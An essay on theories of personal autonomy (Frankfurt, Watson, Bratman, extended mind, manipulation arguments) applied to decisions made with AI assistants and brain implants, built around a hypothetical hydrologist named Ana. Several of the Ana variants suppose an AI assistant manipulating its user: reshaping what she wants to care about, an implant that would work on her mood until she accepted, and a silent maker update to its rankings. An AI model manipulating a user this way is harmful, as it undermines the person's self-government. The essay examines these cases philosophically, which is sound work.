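# Theories of autonomy and decisions made jointly by a person and an AI

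## What it means for a decision made with AI to be one's own

Personal autonomy is the condition of governing one's choices by one's own desires, values and reasoning. Greek writers used the word *autonomia* for cities that made their own laws, and Immanuel Kant applied the idea to the will of a rational person. Autonomy is now a working principle of medical ethics, where respecting it means letting the patient decide, and it appears more and more often in rules for artificial intelligence. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) notes that European regulations often use the term and that there is no agreement on its precise definition, though all theories of autonomy centre on a capacity for self-determination.

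Theories of autonomy disagree mostly about what "one's own" means. Everyone's decisions have outside influences, such as advice, maps and tastes absorbed from parents. Some philosophers hold that a desire is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection. Others look at whether her way of deciding responds to reasons, at how she came by it, or at the social relations around her. AI makes the disagreement more practical, because a system that searches, ranks and drafts does some of the thinking that people used to do themselves.

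In a hypothetical case, an institute in another country offers Ana, a hydrologist, a three-year post. She wants the work, but she also wants to live near her father, whom she has promised not to leave alone for long. For two years she has done most of her planning through an AI assistant that reads her mail and calendar. The assistant compares the cost of living in the two cities, ranks the post abroad first among her options and drafts a letter of acceptance. Ana reads the letter, changes one line and sends it. Her friends say that she has decided to go, but it is harder to say whether she governed that decision herself.

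### What autonomy is not

Moral responsibility is the concept most closely related to autonomy. Autonomy concerns who or what governs Ana's choice, while moral responsibility concerns whether her father may fairly blame her for it or her friends praise her. Either can be present without the other. A man who loses his temper and insults a colleague has hardly governed himself, but he still deserves blame. Many self-governed choices, such as which flat to rent, deserve neither praise nor blame.

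Gary Watson distinguished two senses of responsibility, attributability and accountability, and David Shoemaker argued for a third, answerability. A decision is attributable to Ana if it expresses her own values. She is answerable for it if she can justify it by the reasons on which she judged the post worth taking. She is accountable for it if others may hold her to a demand she has flouted, and may resent what she did or ask her to make amends. The three usually go together in an unaided decision, but they may not when an assistant has done the ranking. Ana knew of her promise when she sent the letter, so her father has grounds to hold her accountable. If he asks why she is going and she can only reply that the post ranked first, her answerability is weak. And if the ranking gave salary far more weight than she does, the decision may not express her values at all, a possibility called an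 attributability gap.

Autonomy is closest to the kind of responsibility called attributability, but some of the literature is about accountability instead. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025), for instance, defines a morally responsible agent as someone whom the moral community can properly hold to its demands. Whether a person is accountable in this sense does not by itself settle whether she governs her choices.

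Political liberty is freedom from interference by the state and by other people. Ana's country lets her emigrate, and she would be just as free to do so if a domineering relative had picked her career. A dissident under house arrest has little political liberty, but she may still live by convictions that she has tested for decades.

Engineers use "autonomous" in another sense, in which a delivery robot is autonomous when it runs without supervision. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues complain that people in the public debate seek to protect human autonomy from machine-learning systems while describing those systems as autonomous. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, separates the two uses by distinguishing three levels of autonomy. Operational autonomy covers immediate reactions to circumstances, strategic autonomy covers weighing options and outcomes,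 and moral autonomy covers acting under norms that the agent acknowledges. Richter argues that machines reach only the operational and strategic levels because their behaviour rests on dispositions, much as sugar is disposed to dissolve in water. Richter concludes that a patient can hand operational and strategic work to a device and keep moral autonomy intact. This is plausible for a stimulator that damps a tremor, but less so for Ana's assistant, because ranking jobs is strategic work that already involves a judgement about what matters.

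Autonomy also differs from the feeling that an act is one's own. Richter cites patients with Parkinson's disease who said they felt like a robot or an electric doll after treatment with electrodes that stimulate the brain. Some ethicists read such remarks as signs of a threat to agency, but the patients were describing an experience, and experience can mislead in either direction. A practised driver may arrive home with no sense of having steered, and a customer influenced by a good salesman may feel that the purchase was entirely her own idea. Ana's contented sense of having decided is therefore only weak evidence that she decided autonomously.

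### One extended agent or two agents together

A hybrid agent is a person coupled so closely with an AI component that the AI does some of the thinking behind the person's decisions. An AI-extender is an AI device that does substantial cognitive work as part of its user's thinking and is not an independent agent. The second term comes from *AI Extenders*, a 2019 paper by Hernández-Orallo and Vold. *AI Extenders* builds on the wider notion of a cognitive extender, which it defines as any external element, physical or virtual, that is coupled to a person so as to enable or improve cognition, and whose benefit is lost entirely when it is taken away. The person may then be worse off than before they had the extender, if their unaided skill has declined in the meantime. A rule of thumb that Ana has learned from her assistant is not an extender, because she keeps it when the phone is off. A drug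 that sharpens attention is not one either, because it works inside the head.

Translation illustrates three ways of using AI. Someone who hands a text to a program and collects the finished version has outsourced the job. Someone who studies the output and learns its better turns of phrase has internalised part of what the program does. An extended translator works back and forth with the program, leaves the easy passages to it, catches its mistakes and ends up with a better text than either could have produced alone.

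Hernández-Orallo and Vold add a notation in which A is the person and E the extender. A[E] is a single agent, the person as extended by the device, A+E is a collective with two members, and A←E is the case in which the machine replaces or overrides the person. In their view, A[E] is an extension and not a collaboration because E lacks autonomy in the engineer's sense, meaning that it supplies a service and does not pursue a task independently. What A[E] creates should belong to A alone, whereas A and E would share what A+E creates. When A[E] makes a mistake, the blame plausibly stays with the human, which gives companies a reason to use extended humans for jobs that the law bars machines from doing alone.

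Telakivi and colleagues, who adopt the contrast, illustrate A[E] with the everyday example of a taxi driver who never works without her navigation app. She gets around the city very competently with it and could hardly find her way without it. It would be strange to say that she and the app had agreed on a route.

The line was easier to draw in 2019 than it is now. An assistant that helps Ana compare two cities while she challenges the comparison could plausibly count as E. An hour later, the same product may take a one-line instruction to find her a flat and carry out the search unsupervised, which looks more like outsourcing or a second agent. The notation therefore fits episodes of use better than products. Hernández-Orallo and Vold also allow that a parent can sometimes extend a child's cognition, and parents are as autonomous as anyone. Lack of autonomy in E therefore cannot be strictly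 necessary, and close coupling must be part of what qualifies something as E.

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) defends the A+E reading. It argues that a human and a machine form a genuine collective agent, without shared consciousness, when their goals align, their abilities complement each other and their interaction is stable. Critics object that these criteria are loose enough to make any good tool part of the agent, a problem called cognitive bloat, and that a machine without practical reason can only be a tool. The paper answers the first objection by separating contributions that constitute the joint process from instrumental ones. It answers the second by holding that collective agency requires stable functional integration, whatever the parts experience. The first answer is weaker. The paper grants that an AI no more internalises human values than a calculator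 appreciates the beauty of a formula, so "aligned goals" can only mean behaving reliably as specified. A thermostat then meets all three criteria, since it behaves as specified, complements its owner's abilities and does both for years. The paper can exclude it only by appealing to the distinction between constitutive and instrumental contributions, which is what the critics dispute.

If Ana and the assistant are A[E], no one else could own the decision, but we can still ask whether she governed it. If they are A+E, the decision belongs to the pair, and the question is how much of it came from her own values and reasoning.

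### Part of the mind or an outside aid

Talk of extension draws on *The extended mind*, in which Clark and Chalmers (1998) proposed that if part of the world does a job that everyone would call thinking were it done in the head, then that part of the world is part of the thinking. Their example is Tetris, a computer game in which the player turns falling shapes to fit a gap. By the measurements they cite, rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds mentally but about 300 with a button, including the time to select the button, and players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that nobody would hesitate to call the rotation cognitive if an implant did it, and they see no good reason to treat the button differently.

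Clark and Chalmers then extended the claim to beliefs. Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in the notebook he always carries and walks there too. Since the entry plays the role for Otto that memory plays for Inga, they conclude that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook. They base this on four features of his case: he rarely acts on such matters without consulting the notebook, he can get the information easily, he automatically endorses what he finds, and he consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, which is why it is there. They consider it arguable whether belief requires the last feature, since people may also acquire beliefs subliminally.

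Defenders of the rival view, embedded cognition, accept that Otto depends on the notebook but deny that it is part of his mind. They see the notebook as a cause of his thinking, much as a ladder helps a painter reach the ceiling without becoming part of the painter.

Ana's assistant does well on the criteria of constant use and easy access, but prior endorsement is a problem. Otto wrote his own notebook, whereas a newly generated ranking contains judgements that Ana has never considered. Otto also meets the trust criterion because he relies on his notebook without stopping to check it. The more automatically Ana accepts her assistant's output, the stronger the case for counting that output as part of her mind, but the weaker the case, on many accounts of autonomy, that she governed the choice. Inga does not check her memory either, but it mostly gives back what she once took in.

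Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, whose position Telakivi and colleagues report, think that the biggest open questions about responsibility, autonomy, privacy and manipulation stay the same whether a device counts as part of the person's mind (the extended view) or as separate from it (the embedded view). They also describe each side's objection to the other. Supporters of the extended view say that treating the device as separate leads the embedded view to overlook harms to the person. Supporters of the embedded view say that the extended view inflates the moral standing of an artefact.

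Clowes and colleagues seem to be right about autonomy, at least, because being inside the mind has never been enough to make a state one's own in the relevant sense. An addict's craving is in her mind and can still defeat her self-government. Even if the assistant were proved to be part of Ana's mind, we would still not know whether it worked in her like a considered judgement or like a craving. Telakivi and colleagues imagine six users of AI-extenders, three helped and three harmed, and notice a temptation to count the device as part of the agent when it helps and as an intrusion when it harms. This suggests that people often settle the moral question before they decide whether the device is part of the agent.

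The classification may still affect how serious it is to tamper with a device. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's environment could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold infer that nobody should tamper with an extender without its user's permission.

### Joint decisions in use and imagined

People with severe paralysis already make small everyday decisions with AI about what to say and how to say it. Bradford Smith has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually takes away control of the muscles, and cannot speak. He types with a brain implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, and is the third person to receive one. In 2025, according to Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan*, he was using Musk's chatbot Grok to draft his responses on the social network X. Fox News' *Brain implant enables ALS patient to communicate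 using AI* adds that Grok also suggests witty replies. A year earlier, another implant company, Synchron, had begun to experiment with ChatGPT in its software. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Has Been Integrated Into a Brain Implant* reports that the program takes in what someone has just said and offers the user a menu of possible answers.

Other implants use AI to decode what a person is trying to say. Casey Harrell, a climate campaigner with ALS, has electrodes in his brain that record his attempts to speak, and algorithms turn the signals into words. *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026) reports that he produced more than 1.9 million words this way in nearly two years. The trial in News India Times' *She lost her voice* works on the same principle: the AI identifies sounds, assembles them into words and builds the sentences. Although the AI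 does a great deal, engineers can count its mistakes because its output can be compared with what the speaker was trying to say. A Russian news report, *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026), gives an error rate of 5.8% at 75 words a minute for one Neuralink participant in the first week of use. A drafted reply has no such error rate, because Smith may not have had a sentence in mind for it to match. He exercises control by accepting the draft, changing it or throwing it away.

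In October 2026 Neuralink demonstrated a form of delegation in which a person sets a goal and an AI agent works out the steps. Infobae's *Neuralink logra que una persona se comunique por teléfono mediante señales cerebrales* (2026) describes how a participant in the company's VOICE speech study imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" and then an order, which a Grok agent carries out on a computer by itself. The system is a long way from routine use. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that Neuralink has tried these prototypes with one participant and has published no detailed figures on the accuracy of command recognition or the reliability of the link to Grok.

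Most devices in the philosophical literature go further than this. Telakivi and colleagues describe their own examples as plausible but hypothetical. Similarly, only the plainest of the four versions of Ana's case has a counterpart in the reports about Smith, though she sends the same letter in all four.

- The assistant proposes and Ana approves. This is Smith's situation with a drafted reply, except that three years of her life depend on it.
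- The assistant has changed what she wants to care about. Two years ago she wished that she were less ambitious. After many conversations with it she wishes that home had less of a hold on her, and she accepts the post in that spirit.
- The assistant would block a refusal. Here Ana has an imaginary implant through which it can shift her mood, and had she been about to decline, it would have worked on her until she accepted. She accepts without any push, so it never acts. Philosophers call such a standby device a counterfactual intervener.
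- The assistant's maker retunes it. An overnight update gives careers more weight in its rankings, nobody tells Ana, and in the morning the post abroad has moved from second place to first.

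## Endorsement by higher-order desires

Ana wants to take the post abroad and also to live near her father. Both desires are hers, but autonomy requires that her choice be her own in a stronger sense. According to one family of theories, it is if the desire she acts on is the one she wants to act on. Harry Frankfurt gave this idea its best-known form in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Watson's anthology *Free Will*, 1982). Frankfurt was writing about free will, but philosophers have also used his account as a theory of autonomy.

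### Persons, wantons and three addicts

A first-order desire is a desire to do something or to refrain from doing it. Many such desires never lead to action, so Frankfurt uses the word "will" only for the effective desire, the one that moves a person all the way to action or would do so if she acted. A person's will can therefore differ from her intention. If a man firmly intends to stay sober and then drinks at a wedding, his will, in this sense, was to drink.

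A second-order desire is a desire about a first-order desire, and it need not be a desire to act differently. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients better, but does not want the craving to make him take it. By contrast, someone may want his desire to concentrate on his work to be his will, the desire that actually moves him to act. Frankfurt calls this kind of second-order desire a second-order volition. He holds that only a being with second-order volitions is a person, and he calls an agent without them, such as a small child or an animal, a wanton. An adult wanton may reason very well about how to get what he wants, but he does not care which of his desires moves him to act.

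Frankfurt illustrates the difference with three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his addiction, fights it and always loses. He satisfies a desire of his own when he takes the drug, but he has sided with his desire to abstain, so he can truly say that the craving moves him against his will. The wanton addict takes the drug without any view about whether the craving should move him. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would restore the craving if it faded.

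The willing addict's will is not free, since the craving would win whatever he thought of it. Frankfurt still maintains that he takes the drug of his own free will, because the craving is effective for two reasons: he is addicted, and he wants it to be effective. Having a free will requires that one could have had a different will, whereas acting of one's own free will requires only that one's will be the will one wants. (Frankfurt had already argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for what they could not have avoided.)

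Endorsement in this sense can be effortless, since some people are kind whenever they want to be, without trying. It can also be unwise. Frankfurt does not restrict the basis on which a person forms a second-order volition, and he allows that they may do so capriciously, without seriously considering what is at stake.

Gerald Dworkin developed a similar view in the same period and made autonomy its explicit subject. "Acting Freely" (1970) argues that a person acts freely if he acts for reasons he does not mind acting from. Dworkin later added a requirement of procedural independence, which excludes cases where manipulation or deception has produced the person's identification with her desires. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he defined autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order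 preferences and values. Frankfurt requires Ana to want her ambition to win, whereas the later Dworkin requires only that she be able to ask whether she wants this and act on her answer, even if she never does so about this letter.

### A fact, a desire and a judgement

Suppose first that the assistant tells Ana that a night train runs between the two cities, which would let her spend every other weekend with her father. Her desires and her attitude to them stay the same, but she would now give up less time with him by following her ambition. If she then accepts the post and wants her ambition to be what moves her, the choice is clearly her own on Frankfurt's account. It would be her own even if the train had stopped running last spring, because his conditions concern only how her desires relate to one another, and a false belief about trains doesn't change that.

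Now suppose the assistant gives Ana a new desire. For a month it sends her material about the institute's work on glacier-fed rivers, and she begins to want to run a field station, which had never occurred to her before. Here too the account gives a clear answer, which depends on how Ana regards the desire. If she wants it to move her, she acts of her own free will. If she thinks it mere vanity but it leads her to accept anyway, she resembles the unwilling addict.

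On Frankfurt's view, the desire's origin makes no difference. He says that if someone else deliberately caused a willing addict's addiction, both of them may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He compares them to two people who each flick a switch for the same light at the same moment, neither knowing of the other. Each is fully, though not solely, responsible for the light's going on. By the same reasoning, the company behind the assistant could be fully responsible for Ana's acceptance without reducing her own responsibility.

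The difficult case is when the assistant supplies the second-order judgement. Ana cannot tell which of her desires she wants to win, so she asks the assistant. It points out that her happiest years were her most ambitious ones and that guilt about home has mostly led her to put things off, and it concludes that she should act on her ambition. If she agrees and comes to want her ambition to win, she has a second-order volition and meets all of Frankfurt's conditions, whether or not it is acceptable for an AI to cause such wants.

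But Ana may shrug and send the letter without endorsing the choice herself, even though the assistant's endorsement is on the screen. She is then a wanton with respect to this choice, although more reflection has gone into it than most people give to a career move. If the assistant counts as part of her mind, as on the A[E] reading, one could reply that its endorsement is hers. Frankfurt's account cannot settle this, because it assumes we already know whose desires make up the hierarchy.

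Ana might also have a standing wish to be moved by whichever desire the assistant recommends. Frankfurt discussed a similar case in a footnote, where he imagined a man who admires someone so much that he wants to be moved by the same desires as that person, without knowing what they are. Normally a person who wants a desire to be her will must already have that desire, but the admirer may not have the desires he wants to be moved by. Frankfurt left open whether this is a real counterexample and, if so, how he would have to amend his claim. Ana's wish has the same form. She has a second-order volition, but the assistant determines which desire it is for.

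Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, draws on Frankfurt to argue that people will lose their autonomy as they hand more decisions to AI, even to an AI that acts in their best interests. Krook describes second-order desires as a matter of self-authorship, in which people are the source of their own desires. Frankfurt's account doesn't require people to be the source of their desires. A person who is glad to let an AI choose her dinner, her job and her partner may have exactly the will she wants, as Frankfurt's willing addict does. Krook compares such people to "happy slaves", and the comparison may be apt, but Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires gives no reason to think that they lack autonomy.

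### The regress and the authority problem

Suppose that Ana's ambition is her own because she has a second-order volition in its favour. That volition is itself a desire, so we can ask what makes it her own. If the answer is a third-order desire, the same question arises about that desire, and so on without end. A finite person cannot complete the series, so if every endorsement needs another behind it, nobody's choice is ever their own. Chen (2024), in *Frankfurt's concept of identification*, sets out the options: accept the regress, cut it off at an arbitrary point, or add something to the hierarchy, which concedes that the hierarchy alone was incomplete.

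The authority problem would remain even if nobody ever had a desire above the second order. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why a higher-order desire should represent the person at all. When two first-order desires conflict, a desire about them is just one more competing desire. A person might also be a wanton about her second-order desires, not caring which of them wins. And a higher-order desire can be as alien to her as any other. At a strict school, Ana might have picked up a wish to be less ambitious that now nags at her and that she would be glad to lose.

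*What on Earth Was I Thinking* (Hinchman 2017) discusses the same difficulty using Michael Bratman's term, "the problem of agential authority", and treats it as a question of attributability. An answer would have to identify which of a person's attitudes have a role in her thinking that makes what results from them her own doing.

### Frankfurt's reply: a decision to stop

Frankfurt foresaw the regress in 1971. He wrote that when a person identifies decisively with a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Someone who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work can properly insist that the question of whether he wants to want this does not arise. Watson objected that a decisive commitment is arbitrary if it is only a refusal to consider higher-order desires any further. If the commitment is what makes the desire one's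 own, he argued, then higher-order desires don't explain this, and a person might as well commit herself directly to a course of action.

In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt tried to show that stopping at some order of desire need not be arbitrary. He compared the person to someone checking a sum, who could add up the column again and again but at some point settles on an answer. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, she decides that no further checking is warranted. She can decide this without judging that no conflicting result will ever turn up, and even if she allows that she may later have reason to revise her decision.

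For desires, the decision must be wholehearted, meaning that the person makes it without reservation. Chen explains this through Frankfurt's distinction between two kinds of conflict. Someone who wants both to see a film and to play football can do one today and the other tomorrow, so both desires can remain his. Sigmund Freud's patient known as the Rat Man both loved and hated his father, a conflict he could not resolve by acting on each feeling at a different time. A person in that condition has to take a side. The rejected feeling may persist, but Frankfurt then considers it external to him, no longer properly his own.

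Chen objects that a wholehearted decision can still be arbitrary. He imagines someone who reflects and decides without any doubt, but can give no reason except that he feels like it. Frankfurt allows capricious volitions, so he has no ground for excluding this one. Chen also thinks wholeheartedness is too strict a requirement, because people often act freely while still torn. He proposes a weaker form of identification, in which a person takes an active part in holding a desire and endorses it without having resolved every conflict. He suggests that freedom and responsibility come in degrees accordingly. This fits Ana better than Frankfurt's standard does, since her crying on the train would be an odd reason to deny that she chose the post.

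Suppose Ana can ask her assistant for reasons when she reflects on her desires. She asks whether she should want her ambition to win, and it produces a persuasive paragraph in favour. She asks whether she should trust that paragraph, and it produces another. Frankfurt remarked in 1971 that common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" keep people from forming desires of ever higher orders. Fatigue does not limit the assistant, which can generate objections as easily as support. If it answers each of her doubts, the conflict fades and she decides without reservation, but she may never become wholehearted about anything if it raises a new doubt every time.

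Adding a column again is useful because a second attempt may go wrong in a different place, but ten runs on the same faulty calculator give little more assurance than one. Ana's tenth exchange with the assistant is more like the tenth run on the calculator, so the disappearance of her doubts is weak evidence that she had good reason to stop. Frankfurt could answer that wholeheartedness is meant to settle what a person's position is, and that this position can be foolish. If so, his reply to the regress still holds as long as Ana herself decides that she has thought enough. She has not decided this if she stops only because the assistant told her in its latest reply that the matter was closed. Even if she has, the authority problem remains, since we still lack an explanation of why this particular absence of doubt should establish her position.

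Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, lists decisive commitment, identification, wholeheartedness and satisfaction among the ideas Frankfurt introduced to stop the ascent to ever higher desires, and questions how far they succeed. In his work of the 1990s, Frankfurt replaced the act of deciding with satisfaction, the state of having no wish to change one's attitudes. This change makes the assistant's task easier, because a soothing reply can leave Ana satisfied without her deciding anything.

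### Watson's reply: values

Watson's own proposal bases authority on a person's values rather than on a desire's rank in a hierarchy. He distinguishes valuing something from merely desiring it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing anything good in doing so. He gives the urge no weight at all, rather than a small weight that other considerations override. A person's values are the principles and ends that she would set out, in a calm moment and without deceiving herself, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

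A person's valuational system consists of the considerations that lead her to judge what is best, all things considered, and her motivational system consists of whatever moves her to act. She acts freely to the extent that the two coincide. This view avoids the regress because her initial judgements are about courses of action. Ana asks whether to take the post before she asks which of her desires should move her, and if she judges the post best, she will usually, for the same reasons, want her ambition to move her.

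Watson also has an answer to the authority problem. A person can disown one of her principles, but only from the standpoint of others that she keeps. If she disowned them all, she would have no standpoint left, and so no identity as an agent. This is a better answer than Frankfurt's, but it gives authority to the system as a whole and not to each judgement within it, so a judgement she acquired last night may still be alien to the rest.

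One of Watson's examples is close to Ana's situation. He writes that a person may be reluctant to move away from her family and feel guilty at the thought, although the reluctance comes entirely from her upbringing and not from any present judgement about what she ought to do. This reluctance is not one of her values, however moral it feels. So if Ana's attachment to home is only a habit of this sort, she loses no freedom by leaving. But if she judges that a promise to an old man should count for a great deal, leaving may go against her values.

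An assistant that produces reasons on request makes this harder to tell, because Watson identifies values partly by what a person can articulate, and the assistant can articulate almost anything. After an evening with it, Ana can explain fluently why a defensible life is one devoted to discovery. Watson's paper contains two partial checks. First, if she were never inclined to act on this supposed value, that would be evidence against its being hers. Second, he warns that a desire, or a condition such as drunkenness, can temporarily colour a person's judgement, so that she judges differently before and after it. If Ana believes in a life of discovery only while the conversation is open, she is in much the same position. Neither check works against an assistant she consults every day, since its influence may never lapse long enough to be noticed.

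According to Metapsychology's review of Watson's collected essays, *Agency and Answerability*, Frankfurt thought that Watson portrayed people as too judicious, and replied that they do not always need to evaluate their desires. The reviewer doubts that Watson held such an intellectual view, and reports that he later distinguished what a person cares about from what she values or endorses as an end. This distinction seems right. Ana may care about her father's house far more than she could justify, and a decision that expressed only what she could justify would leave out part of what matters to her.

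### Bratman's reply: policies

Bratman looks for authority in the way people organise their lives over time. His *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) starts from three features of adult human agents: they reflect on their motives, they make plans and policies, and they understand themselves as persisting through projects they begin, develop and complete. A self-governing policy is a general intention about which desires to treat as reasons when deliberating, and how much weight to give them. Someone might have a policy of giving no weight to the desire for revenge. Ana might have a policy of giving her father's welfare great weight whenever she decides where to live.

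On Bratman's view, such a policy represents her own standpoint because it connects her decisions over time, such as what she decides in March and what she does in October. On theories of personal identity that descend from John Locke, connections of this kind are part of what makes her the same person throughout. A passing wish about her desires does not connect her decisions in this way, even if it is of a higher order. Bratman's view also answers the regress, since a policy gets its authority from connecting her decisions and does not need a further policy to endorse it. Bratman adds that the person must be satisfied with the policy, meaning that her other policies of this kind do not conflict with it.

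His account handles reasons supplied on request better than the others do. The assistant may talk Ana into a policy of putting her career first one night, but if she has forgotten it by morning, the policy has not organised her conduct and there is no basis for treating it as her own. If she keeps to it for months, turning down invitations and telling her father what to expect, it matters much less that the policy began as generated text.

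The difficulty comes when the assistant maintains the policy as well as suggesting it. It can store the weights, apply them to each new offer and remind Ana of them whenever she wavers. Her decisions in March and October will then be consistent, but this may be because of a stored file rather than her own intentions, which were supposed to connect them. A forgetful person can keep her decisions consistent with a paper diary, and we still regard the plans in it as hers. The comparison holds as long as Ana treats the stored policy as one she has decided on and could revise. If she no longer knows what the weights are, she can hardly be said to have a policy, even though her choices are consistent.

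### What endorsement shows at the moment of choice

Leaving aside how Ana came to be as she is, she is not acting against her will when she sends the letter if she wants her ambition to move her, judges the post worth taking and has no policy that tells against it. In that case she has taken a side in her own conflict, and the letter expresses that side, not just her strongest impulse. Her friends would have some reason to restrain an unwilling addict who begged them to, but they have no reason of that kind to stop Ana. Some decisions made with AI fail this test of endorsement, including the one in which she shrugged and let the reply on the screen stand.

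The test cannot distinguish Ana from a second Ana with exactly the same desires, values and policies, all deliberately instilled by her assistant. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people to want the lives it assigns them, could have effective second-order volitions. He admits in a note that the difficulty applies equally to his own theory. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004) similarly argues against Frankfurt's later work that we also need to know how a person came to be satisfied, because satisfaction that merely happens to someone does not make her free. Dworkin's requirement of procedural independence was meant to fill this gap, but examining Ana only on the evening she sends the letter would not show whether she meets it.

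## When AI shapes what a person wants to want

In one version of Ana's case, two years of conversations with the assistant have left her wishing she were less attached to home. If the assistant gave her both the stronger ambition and her approval of it, she passes the tests of endorsement only because it influenced what she wants to want as well as what she wants. If it had changed only her first-order desires, they would have conflicted with what she wanted to want, and she might have noticed.

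Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, explains why Frankfurt's critics so often turn to a person's past. For Frankfurt, identifying with a desire makes it the person's own, so critics naturally ask how she came to have the attitudes by which she identifies with it. To press the question, philosophers have imagined people whose desires and endorsements both came from someone else.

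### Beth, Sally, Plum and Ernie

The best-known pair of cases comes from Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who puts her work first because of values she developed herself. Beth is just as gifted but cares about other things too. Their dean wants more output from Beth, so he hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values and remove the values that competed with them. Beth now puts her work first too, and when she reflects on this, she approves. The two women want, value and endorse the same things, yet Mele holds that only Ann governs herself in this matter. If he is right, the difference must lie in how each woman came to have her values.

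Cyr (2019), in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, retells the story with a student, and his version shows how normal such a person's thinking can look. The student, Beth, is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs the reasons on both sides and stays home to study.

In a later and more violent version by Mele, Sally goes to bed as one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, a murderer who deliberately trained himself out of his remaining scruples, but leave her memory intact. Sally wakes up astonished to find that she wants to kill a neighbour. She checks the desire against her values, finds that it fits them perfectly, and kills him that afternoon. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, expect many readers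 to hold Chuck responsible for his killings but not Sally for hers.

These stories count against theories that look only at a person's present state. Derk Pereboom's four cases challenge a broader view called compatibilism, which holds that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Mickelson (2017) sets out the cases in *The Routledge Companion to Free Will*. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White after some self-centred reasoning.

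- In Case 1, neuroscientists produce Plum's mental states from moment to moment with a device like a radio.
- In Case 2, they cannot control him directly, but they created him with a program that often makes him weigh reasons selfishly.
- In Case 3, a strict upbringing has the same effect.
- In Case 4, Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic universe.

Pereboom says that even in Case 1, Plum meets the conditions that compatibilists have proposed. Plum acts in character and not from an irresistible desire, his higher-order desires agree with the one he acts on, and he can adjust his conduct in response to reasons, including moral ones. Most people still think he is not responsible. Pereboom then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in any way that matters, so Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determine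 his decision in every case.

In Mele's zygote argument, Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out that a particular zygote will grow into a man, Ernie, who will one day judge it best to do what brings the event about, and she assembles that zygote in a woman. Ernie grows up sane, well informed and exceptionally self-controlled, and nobody brainwashes him or tampers with him in any other way. If he is still not free, and if his origin does not differ significantly from that of other people in such a universe, then they are not free either.

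De Marco and Cyr give the general form of these arguments:

1. The manipulated person is neither free nor responsible when she does the thing in question.
2. Nothing that bears on freedom or responsibility distinguishes her from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
3. Therefore ordinary people in a deterministic world are neither free nor responsible.

The argument may not depend on determinism. Mele changes Case 2 so that every few seconds there is a tiny chance the program will incapacitate Plum. It never does, and Plum seems no more responsible than before. Mickelson reports that some philosophers, including her, therefore think the problem is luck in the traits that make people who they are, which would threaten freedom whatever the laws of nature are.

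A similar argument applies to Ana and doesn't depend on physics. Nobody chooses the parents, schools and books that form their first values. If the assistant's influence means that Ana's wish is not her own, and that influence is not relevantly different from an ordinary upbringing, then hardly anyone has wishes of their own. A defender of the assistant can reason in the opposite direction and say that people plainly do have wishes of their own, so Ana does too.

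### Which premise to deny

Those who take the hard line deny the first premise and accept that the manipulated person is responsible. Frankfurt, who gives no weight to where a desire came from, accepts this without reservation. Michael McKenna defends a softer version that starts from Case 4 of Pereboom's series. He argues that an open-minded person should be undecided about whether Plum is responsible in that case and, if the cases do not differ in any relevant way, should be undecided about Case 1 as well. Defenders of this approach also point to new parents and religious converts, some of whom change radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled.

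Talbert imagines that manipulation has turned Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. He argues that if she maliciously injures someone, her victim can reasonably blame her, because blame responds to ill will and she bears ill will, however she came by it. This seems sound as an argument about accountability. Ana's father may resent her broken promise even if the assistant steered her into breaking it. But the argument gives no reason to think that Ana governed her choice. John Martin Fischer has suggested that intuitions about manipulated people are really about their autonomy, which he does not think responsibility requires. If he is right, one can blame Beth and still deny that she is autonomous.

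Defenders of the soft line accept that the manipulated person is not responsible but deny the second premise, so they have to name the difference. Some locate it in the manipulator, and others in the way the new attitudes bypassed the person's control over her own mind. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that in a case like Plum's the manipulators' activity becomes part of the causal process, so the result is not an exercise of intentional agency. That may answer Case 1, but it helps little with Ana's case, because her assistant is not directly manipulating her thoughts while she edits a letter.

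De Marco and Cyr describe the main worry about soft-line replies, which is that a critic can probably invent a new victim who meets whatever condition a philosopher proposes. Ernie is such a victim for bypassing views, since Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass. Ana's case differs from his because she already had a settled character when she first used an assistant. A child who has talked to one since the age of four would be a harder case.

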